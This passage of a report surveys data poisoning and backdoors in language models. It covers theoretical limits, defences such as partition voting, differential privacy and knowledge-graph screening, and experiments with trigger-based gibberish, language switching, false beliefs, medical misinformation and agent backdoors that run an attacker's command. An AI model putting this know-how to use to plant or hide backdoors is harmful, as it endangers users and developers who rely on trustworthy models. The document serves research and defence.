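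The following model is an illustration, far simpler than any real language model. Suppose a model learns how to continue a cue, such as an odd phrase or the name of a drug, purely by counting the training documents that contain it. If $p$ of those documents are poisoned and $c$ are clean, the share of bad continuations it learns is

$$\frac{p}{p+c}$$

For fixed $p$ and $c$, the share of bad continuations does not depend on the size of the corpus. With $p = 250$ and $c = 0$, the share is 100%, whether the rest of the corpus holds a million documents or ten billion. With $p = 250$ and $c = 10{,}000$, it is about 2.4%. To make half the continuations bad, the attacker needs one poisoned document for each of the $c$ clean documents.

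An attacker who invents a trigger ensures that $c$ is zero, so this kind of backdoor needs few poisoned pages. A lie about a village councillor whom forty web pages mention also needs few, but a lie about aspirin needs many because so many clean pages discuss it. As with the words in the spam filter, a bigger corpus forces the attacker to add more poison only if it brings in more clean pages about the same thing.

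Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reached a similar result more rigorously in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. For a training set of $N$ examples and a question that even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer, they conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples. One case they prove is pure memorisation, where the answers to $m$ different inputs are unrelated. Here $n$ is roughly $m$, so the limit is about $N/m$, the average number of clean examples per input. A million examples spread over 10,000 facts gives 100 per fact, so roughly 100 poisoned examples can spoil any one of them. Ten million examples over 100,000 facts gives the same limit. The attacker in this proof knows how the clean data is distributed and can delete examples as well as add them, which is more than most real attackers can do. The limit also holds only up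 to a constant factor, which could be large.

The counting model has obvious faults. With $c = 0$ it predicts that a single document is enough, but in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. It also leaves out what a language model infers from related material. A model trained on nothing about a particular drug combination may still have learned a good deal from material about similar drugs, so $c$ is seldom zero for a real topic, though it can be for a made-up trigger.

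For belief manipulation, the counting model correctly predicts that more poison has more effect, but it overestimates how much the effect grows. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports how often models preferred the attacker's choice from a pair of entities. The smallest model did so 55.3% of the time after clean training, 58.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The hundredfold increase in poison made the shift from the clean-training result only about six times larger, whereas the counting model would predict close to a hundredfold increase when the poisoned share is this small.

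### When clean data makes the poison stronger

The counting model also treats clean documents without the cue as irrelevant. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can strengthen a backdoor during fine-tuning. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for users called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

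Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the German. They rule out the task as the cause and leave the name. In a simple regression model of this process, the fraction of the behaviour that the model picks up is

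$$L = \frac{1}{1 + b/p + b/(a + qm)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $m$ is the number of clean examples without the trigger, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $b = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%.

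As $m$ grows, $L$ approaches $p/(p+b)$. This is the counting model with a fixed resistance $b$ in place of the clean documents, and it no longer predicts that one poisoned document is enough. When $p$ is far below $b$, the backdoor has little effect, however much clean data there is. The regression still fails to predict some results, including one model that learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data.

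The finding matters to data buyers because a customer who tests a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone might find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with their own clean examples. But the clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. In their language-model experiments, they fine-tuned two small models and did not test pretraining, where most of the corpus looks nothing like any particular poisoned document.

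### Fewer examples, stronger triggers

An attacker can sometimes make up for having few poisoned examples by making each one more extreme. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in simple classifiers and some neural networks. The attacker needs only general facts about the training data, such as its size and the range of its values. The attacker picks a random direction in the input space along which ordinary examples hardly vary, and places the poisoned example far out along it. Little clean data contradicts the poison there, much as no clean document contradicts an invented trigger.

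For a linear classifier, however, the distance in the proof grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The attacker still needs only one example, but it must be more abnormal as the dataset grows. On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues needed much less than the worst-case distance, but they did not study whether a filter would notice the example. It is also unclear what the equivalent would be in text, since a language model reads words from a fixed vocabulary and a web page cannot contain a word a thousand times "larger" than usual.

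In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how much stronger a trigger must be when less of the data is poisoned. They compare a linear classifier with a single artificial neuron that can learn a feature of its own. In the linear classifier, poisoning a fraction $\pi$ of one class with a trigger of strength $\alpha$ tilts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. Adding the trigger to an input moves it by $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The neuron squares its feature. Training gives that square a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the trigger adds a further factor of $\alpha^2$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 therefore needs a trigger 100 times stronger against the linear classifier,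 but only 10 times stronger against the neuron. In both cases the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to $\pi^2$, so it is very hard to see when $\pi$ is small.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the finding that a near-constant number of documents can poison language models of different sizes, but it does not fully explain that finding. If the trigger stays the same, as a fixed phrase does, then under their formula the attack stays equally strong only if the poisoning rate $\pi$ is constant, so the number of poisoned documents must grow with the dataset. They do show that older theory, built on models that learn no features, overestimates how much poison an attacker needs. They checked their formula at rates of fractions of 1% and above, which are hundreds to thousands of times higher than those in the pretraining experiments with 250 documents.

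Theory suggests that the damage from an availability attack depends mainly on the poisoning rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to $r^{a}$, where $r$ is the poisoning rate. The simplest theory gives $a = 2$, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In this theory, a model trained on clean data is at a minimum of the loss. A small amount of poison moves it a distance proportional to $r$, and the loss near the minimum rises with the square of that distance.

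The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. They solve a regression problem with such data exactly and find an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows with the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data is plentiful. The number $q$ is smaller when extreme examples are more common. For $q = 4$, a tenth of the poison would leave about 21% of the damage in the first case and 3% in the second. Extending this to language models requires a further assumption about the shape of their loss, which Halder and colleagues present as a hypothesis. But with any positive exponent, a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the corpus grows.

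### Voting over separate slices

Some defences come with a proof that a given amount of poison cannot change the result. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training examples into separate slices, trains one model on each, and returns the answer most of the models give. A hash of each example's content determines its slice, so an attacker cannot move other people's examples to different slices. Each inserted example falls into one slice and can change at most one model's vote.

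Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31. Nineteen inserted documents can switch at most 19 votes, which leaves 51 to 50 and the same winner. A twentieth could reverse the result. In general, the winner stays the same if the number of inserted or deleted documents is no more than half the gap between the top two answers, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap is first reduced by one vote. An edit counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two slices, so the same vote withstands only nine edited documents. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the votes without knowing which documents, if any, are poisoned.

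The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. If it does, the models will vote for the wrong answer without any poisoning.

Levine and Feizi guaranteed the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Photographs are harder to classify, so each model needs more examples and the data can be divided into fewer slices. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. Wang and colleagues doubled the CIFAR-10 guarantee just by giving each model altered copies of its images,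 which helps it learn from fewer originals. If their conjecture is right, no other defence can outperform voting by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models learn as efficiently as possible.

### Limiting the influence of each document

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stricter guarantee and usually requires more noise. The same limit applies to a poisoned document, and the factors multiply, so $k$ poisoned documents can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

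With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five documents can raise the probability of the attacker's outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. If a model trained on clean data had a 1% chance of adopting some false belief, the five documents could raise that to at most 1.65%. For 250 documents the factor is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is useless. To keep the factor at 1.65 for 250 documents, the developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.002$. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) tested attacks on two standard kinds of private learner and found the same pattern, with the learners resisting a few poisoned items but not many.

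### Why neither suits frontier pretraining

A vote needs at least 501 models, all in agreement, to withstand 250 insertions. NIST cites 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Dividing them among 501 models would leave each with about 22 billion, enough for a model with about a billion parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters. The developer would have to replace one very large model with 501 small ones and run all of them for every answer. Chatbots also write paragraphs instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Two models that agree on the facts will rarely use the same words, so it isn't obvious what they should vote on.

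Differential privacy requires only a single model, but that model is worse than an ordinary one trained with the same computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between privacy, computation and model quality. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced what was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start, and acknowledges that such models still perform worse than ordinary ones.

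The two defences share a problem that cheaper computing would not solve. Both limit how much a handful of documents can change a model, but a model also learns obscure facts from only a handful of documents. If only 40 genuine pages mention the village councillor, at least 461 of the 501 models were trained on nothing about her, so a vote on her record would mean little. The defences therefore give the least protection to the topics that are easiest to poison, unless the developer accepts a model with very little information about them.

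### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The attackers discussed so far control only some of the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who trains the whole model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company for a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

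Goldwasser and colleagues build two kinds of undetectable backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
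| What the tester can do | Send inputs and see the outputs | Read every weight and all the training data |
| What the trainer tampers with | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard to solve |
| Someone who sees backdoored inputs | Still cannot make a new one | Can make as many as they like |

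The signature backdoor uses digital signatures, the same technology that proves a software update is genuine. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it takes over the output. A tester without the key could send inputs for years without hitting a valid signature, but someone who inspected the model's inner workings might notice the checker.

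The random-feature backdoor applies to networks whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity, tied to a secret list of numbers. In the version with cosine features, adding the secret list to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the classifier's decision. Inspection doesn't reveal the backdoor, because to tell these weights from ones drawn honestly, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem of the kind some modern encryption relies on.

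A person who only writes web pages cannot do either, because they don't choose the model's random numbers or add components to it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", since spectral methods can find statistical traces of the poisoned examples. This is a judgement about one family of defences, not a proof that a developer will find a backdoor planted through data. Experiments are needed to measure how well detection works in practice.

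A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. In the random-feature case, the training data is clean and the training algorithm is the agreed one, so even perfect provenance records for the dataset would not reveal the backdoor. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it is the strongest theoretical argument for treating a third-party model as a supply-chain risk. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under further training by gradient descent.

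Buyers still have some options that don't depend on finding the backdoor. They could require cryptographic proof that covers both the agreed training procedure and the random numbers used in it. They could also average the model's output over many slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels a backdoor that relies on very small changes to the input. But a supplier who knows how much the buyer alters the inputs can design the backdoor to need a larger change. These results all concern classifiers, and no one has shown that the random-feature backdoor survives in networks that keep training their first layer, as language models do.

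### From proofs to real systems

A proof needs a formal definition of good behaviour, and partition voting defines it as giving the same answer. If 70 of the 101 models repeat a falsehood that was already common on the web, the guarantee covers that falsehood too. In their proofs about AI agents, Villa and colleagues likewise assume a formal test of whether an output is helpful and harmless, yet they write that for general-purpose systems "neither correctness nor usefulness can be algorithmically defined". It is easy to write a test for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but a test for false drug advice would need a complete and correct account of how drugs interact. Proofs are therefore better suited to the Information Security side of poisoning than to Information Integrity.

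An attack may still fail when it uses more poisoned documents than a theoretical guarantee covers. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, differential privacy gives no useful bound for 250 documents, but the added noise might still defeat them. Developers also can't use a proof that a vote withstands 19 insertions to determine whether an attacker has made 19 or 19,000. Researchers still have to run poisoning experiments to find out how many documents are enough to poison a language model with billions of parameters.

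## Experiments that poison a model's pretraining data

The most direct way to find out how much poison it takes to make a language model misbehave is to pretrain one copy on clean text and another on the same text with a known amount of poison mixed in, then compare the two. If the copies differ in nothing else and only the poisoned one misbehaves, the poison caused the misbehaviour. Studies of commercial chatbots can rarely establish cause so firmly, because outsiders do not see the training data and have no clean copy for comparison.

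Pretraining is expensive, so these researchers use models far smaller than the largest commercial ones. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker needs a crawler to find the documents and the developer's filters to keep them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studies that collection and filtering stage. The experiments below measure the damage once the documents are in the training set.

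### How many documents plant a backdoor

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then the largest pretraining poisoning experiment. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

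The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, which made 24 combinations. The researchers trained each combination three times, 72 models in total, because chance affects every training run.

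The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish when a made-up keyword appeared. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the keyword. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A model fresh from pretraining only continues the text it receives, so it will follow a harmful request with harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor. A backdoor that switches off refusals can therefore be measured only after the model has learned to refuse.

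To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, a standard score for how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token in view of the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random words have very low probabilities, so their perplexity is high. The researchers had each model continue 300 test excerpts, once with the keyword and once without, and compared the two scores. They took a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text is noticeably worse.

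The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed in all of them with 100. The models wrote normally without the keyword.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training set, or roughly one token in 620,000. The table compares those 250 documents with the number of the same length an attacker would need to reach 0.1%, the rate in an important earlier experiment.

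| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could quickly write 250 documents, or have a language model write them, but writing 155,000 and getting them all into a training set would take an organised campaign.

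"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the number of poisoned documents needed differed somewhat between models. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the two largest models begin to write gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer. The attack with 100 documents may have only narrowly failed on the larger models, since they began to write gibberish at about that point in runs with more poisoned documents. The study tested only three counts, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250.

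Clean documents don't contain an invented keyword, so they don't counteract what a model learns about it from poisoned ones. This is one reason why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution from extra clean text.

They repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German when a trigger appears. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. The researchers resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also started from three points: about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway,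 and almost at the end. In each case, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples, where a batch is the group of examples a model processes between parameter updates.

Four of those batches hold about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. The difference is partly because the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers concentrated them in fewer batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times before it learns the behaviour. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour with thinly scattered poison, not to language models in general.

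An earlier experiment had come close to this threshold. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, also using a gibberish backdoor. They lowered the poisoning rate in tenfold steps from 0.1% to 0.0001% and found a clear effect down to 0.001%. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a given rate always meant the same amount of poison, and the experiment could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered.

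The two studies' thresholds are fairly similar when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues' lies between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, and the later study's between 168,000 and 420,000. The thresholds differ more in number of documents, because Zhang and colleagues used short imitation chats, and a million tokens of those would be a few thousand documents. Neither study varied the length of the documents while holding their number fixed, so it is still unclear whether the attack's success depends on the number of documents or the amount of text. Anthropic remarks that an attacker with one page guaranteed to be in the training data could simply make it longer. That would work if the amount of text is what matters, but the study does not establish this.

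### What later training removes

A backdoor in a freshly pretrained model matters to the public only if it survives the training that turns the model into a product. Souly and colleagues tested this on the German-switching backdoor but not on the gibberish one. After the poison had taken full effect, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps of one batch each. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. The rate of decline also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had tried only three mixtures and declined to say why. Pythia's full pretraining run has 143,000 steps, so the test covers only a small part of the training that a model poisoned early would still go through.

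Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, which would help an attacker. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but this mostly stopped after training on more clean text. Testers are more likely to find a backdoor by accident if it responds to similar phrases, so poison that enters early may produce a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. One poisoned model scored within a percentage point of the clean model on seven common benchmarks, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor either.

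A short round of fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers was much more effective, and almost eliminated the backdoor. The researchers used this as a stand-in for safety training, in which a model learns to give good answers to bad requests. It was an easy test for the defence, however, because the examples taught the model the opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists, or what it does, could write such examples only by luck.

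Zhang and colleagues used a process closer to commercial training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and trained them on clean preference data. They tested four behaviours in separate models.

The gibberish backdoor survived almost unchanged. In some models, every response to a prompt with the trigger was gibberish, while responses without the trigger looked the same as a clean model's. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its hidden instructions, also survived. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of those instructions than clean models did under a handwritten attack. False beliefs, which needed no trigger, survived too.

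The backdoor for evading safety training, often called a jailbreak, failed. When a harmful request included the trigger, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. But the trigger still affected them, often making them write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the text in a full training run, may have been too weak to learn something as complicated as a coherent harmful answer. If so, the failure offers little reassurance about stronger models.

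Another plausible explanation is that clean training removes only the behaviours its examples happen to cover. Safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, so it directly counters a jailbreak. The nonsense keyword never appears in ordinary fine-tuning data, so nothing there counters the rule that the keyword calls for gibberish. This explanation also fits the German test, but neither study was designed to check it.

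### False claims that need no trigger

Belief manipulation is the behaviour closest to NIST's idea of Information Integrity. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. The poisoned documents consistently favoured one side of each comparison, which for the facts was always the wrong side. After the later training, the researchers reworded the comparisons and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a reply favouring the attacker's side or to one favouring the other.

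The poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's choice on both products and facts. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with made-up areas for both states as support. These figures might have made the claim more convincing to a user who asked for evidence.

The test is limited because a model may assign a higher probability to the false sentence than to the true one and still give a hedged or correct answer in its own words. The attack also required a lot of poisoned text. A rate of 0.1% meant 100 million poisoned tokens, or about a million for each comparison if the poison was spread evenly. Each comparison therefore took more than twice as many tokens as the 250-document experiment needed for a whole backdoor. Competition from clean text about Texas and California could explain the difference.

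In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient safety site, says that even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. According to NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system whose researchers took part, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

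As in the counting model, the effect of the falsehoods depends on their share of the text on the same subject. If text about one vaccine makes up 0.01% of a dataset, an attacker who fills another 0.001% with false claims about it has written roughly a tenth of the training text on that vaccine. The same 0.001% would probably have much less effect if the attacker spread it over all of medicine.

Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage. They consist mostly of exam questions from across medicine, and few of the questions cover any one subject. If 5 questions in 1,000 concern the poisoned subject and the model gets all 5 wrong, its score drops by half a percentage point, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The multiple-choice format can also hide the damage, because a model can choose the right answer from a list and still make a false claim when a patient asks an open question.

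Alber and colleagues therefore proposed screening a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. The screen looks up the medical claims in an answer and flags those the graph does not support. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster, reports that it could catch about 90% of harmful content.

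A screen that catches nine-tenths of harmful answers is useful, but how useful depends on how many sound answers it also flags. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch about 90. If it also wrongly flagged one in twenty of the sound answers, a pharmacist would have to review 495 false alarms to find those 90. The screen can also check only subjects already in the graph, and new treatments take time to be added. But like the hospital's check against a drug-interaction database, it works without information about the attack or access to the developer's data.

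### Backdoors that make an agent act

The behaviours so far are all text, which a person can read and reject. An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files or running commands on a computer. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poison in the pretraining data alone can make an agent issue a command that an attacker chose. The command would download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. The attacker could change that program at any time, and so could change the harm even after the model was trained.

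The researchers, several of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which takes a request in plain English and answers with computer commands. They did this in three stages, all on clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preference data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and was rewarded for attempts that passed an automatic check.

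The backdoor survived all three training stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective kind of trigger, 92.0% of test prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before these stages the share averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. Clean fine-tuning therefore made the backdoor easier to detect, and a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have badly underestimated it.

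The researchers compared two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, and a rare string that someone would have to plant in material the agent reads. The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
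|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues lead with the 32-try figures, arguing that a deployed agent serves many users and an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which machine is affected, but the relevant figure for one user making one request is the single-try figure, which is much lower.

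The gap between the two figures also shows that the risk varied across prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came from a small group of prompts, and the rest had almost no chance of producing the command.

Controls strongly suggest that the poisoning caused this result. Clean models never produced the command, even with a trigger in the prompt. Poisoned models given matching prompts without the trigger produced it in at most 0.06% of responses. Standard benchmarks of general ability did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

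The results varied widely from run to run, however. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The results also depended on the style of the poisoned documents. A different style, at the same 0.1% rate, reduced the 92.7% to 3.2%. An attacker can't do trial runs on a company's next model, so a poor choice of style could waste the effort.

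The test setting was also narrow. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 written requests for each kind of trigger and counted a success when the command appeared in its answer. A language model checked a sample of the answers and judged that nearly all of the commands would have worked if run. But many real agents ask permission before running a risky command, or run in an isolated environment that limits what the command can reach. The experiment measured how often the agents produced the command, which is only part of a user's risk of harm.

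### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Behaviour | Models | Amount of poison | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish on a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 0.00016% to 0.0035% in the standard runs | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | German on a trigger | 6.9 billion, from a partly trained model | 0.1% to 5% of examples during a short run | Faded slowly in clean pretraining; nearly gone after targeted fine-tuning |
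| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish on a trigger | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1%, and as little as 0.001% | Survived fine-tuning and preference training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Revealing hidden instructions on a trigger | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | Survived both |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unsafe answers on a trigger | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | No measurable effect after either |
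| Zhang and colleagues | False or biased comparisons, no trigger | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | Survived both |
| Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | Models trained on an altered public dataset | 0.001% of tokens | Harm measured against clean training |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command from an agent, on a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1%, about 500,000 documents | Survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |

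The most important difference in the table is between 250 and 500,000 documents. People who hear about the agent result could easily combine it with the better-known number and conclude that 250 web pages are enough to take over somebody's computer. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts in the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study.

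The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues measured the behaviour after three stages of clean training and the 2025 study measured it before any. The low-dose result also comes from a single run, in which 2,500 documents did slightly better than twenty times as many. Even so, the comparison suggests that an exact command is harder to plant than gibberish. Fine-tuning experiments also suggest this, since *SilentCall* (2026) could not use fewer than 750 poisoned examples to install a hidden action in an agent.

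Results differ on whether larger models are easier to poison. Size made little difference to attacks meant to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable only to the backdoor that revealed hidden instructions. In the agent experiment, success rose steeply with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at commercial scale, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They also note that many developers now train models on extra high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that the effect of this stage on poisoning is unknown.

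The 2025 study used at most twice the standard ratio of text to parameters, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run often train it on many times that ratio. A backdoor learned early in such a run would have to survive far more training on clean text than in any of these experiments.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to put poisoned documents while the attacker needs no more of them. Anthropic is more cautious about what this means in practice, because it thinks the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting documents they control into a training set, rather than writing enough of them. These points can both be true, since a larger crawl takes in more pages that strangers can edit, but an attacker gains from this only if the poisoned pages also get past the filters.

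Only companies that train very large models can check whether the results hold at that scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that these companies plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several known rates, then test which ones remain in the finished product. This would be a controlled experiment on a commercial model, and it would add little to the cost of a training run they had already planned.

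## Experiments that poison fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning datasets are so small that a few poisoned examples can affect the model. Ten poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 make up 1% of the data, thousands of times the share that 250 documents had in the largest pretraining experiment. The attacker's main problem is again getting the examples into the dataset, since pages on the open web seldom go straight into fine-tuning data. The attacker has to work for a data supplier or an annotation contractor, contribute to a project that accepts outside examples, or upload a dataset to a public hub such as Hugging Face and wait for developers to download it. Poison added at this stage is also followed by less clean training that could weaken its effect.

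### Poisoned instructions

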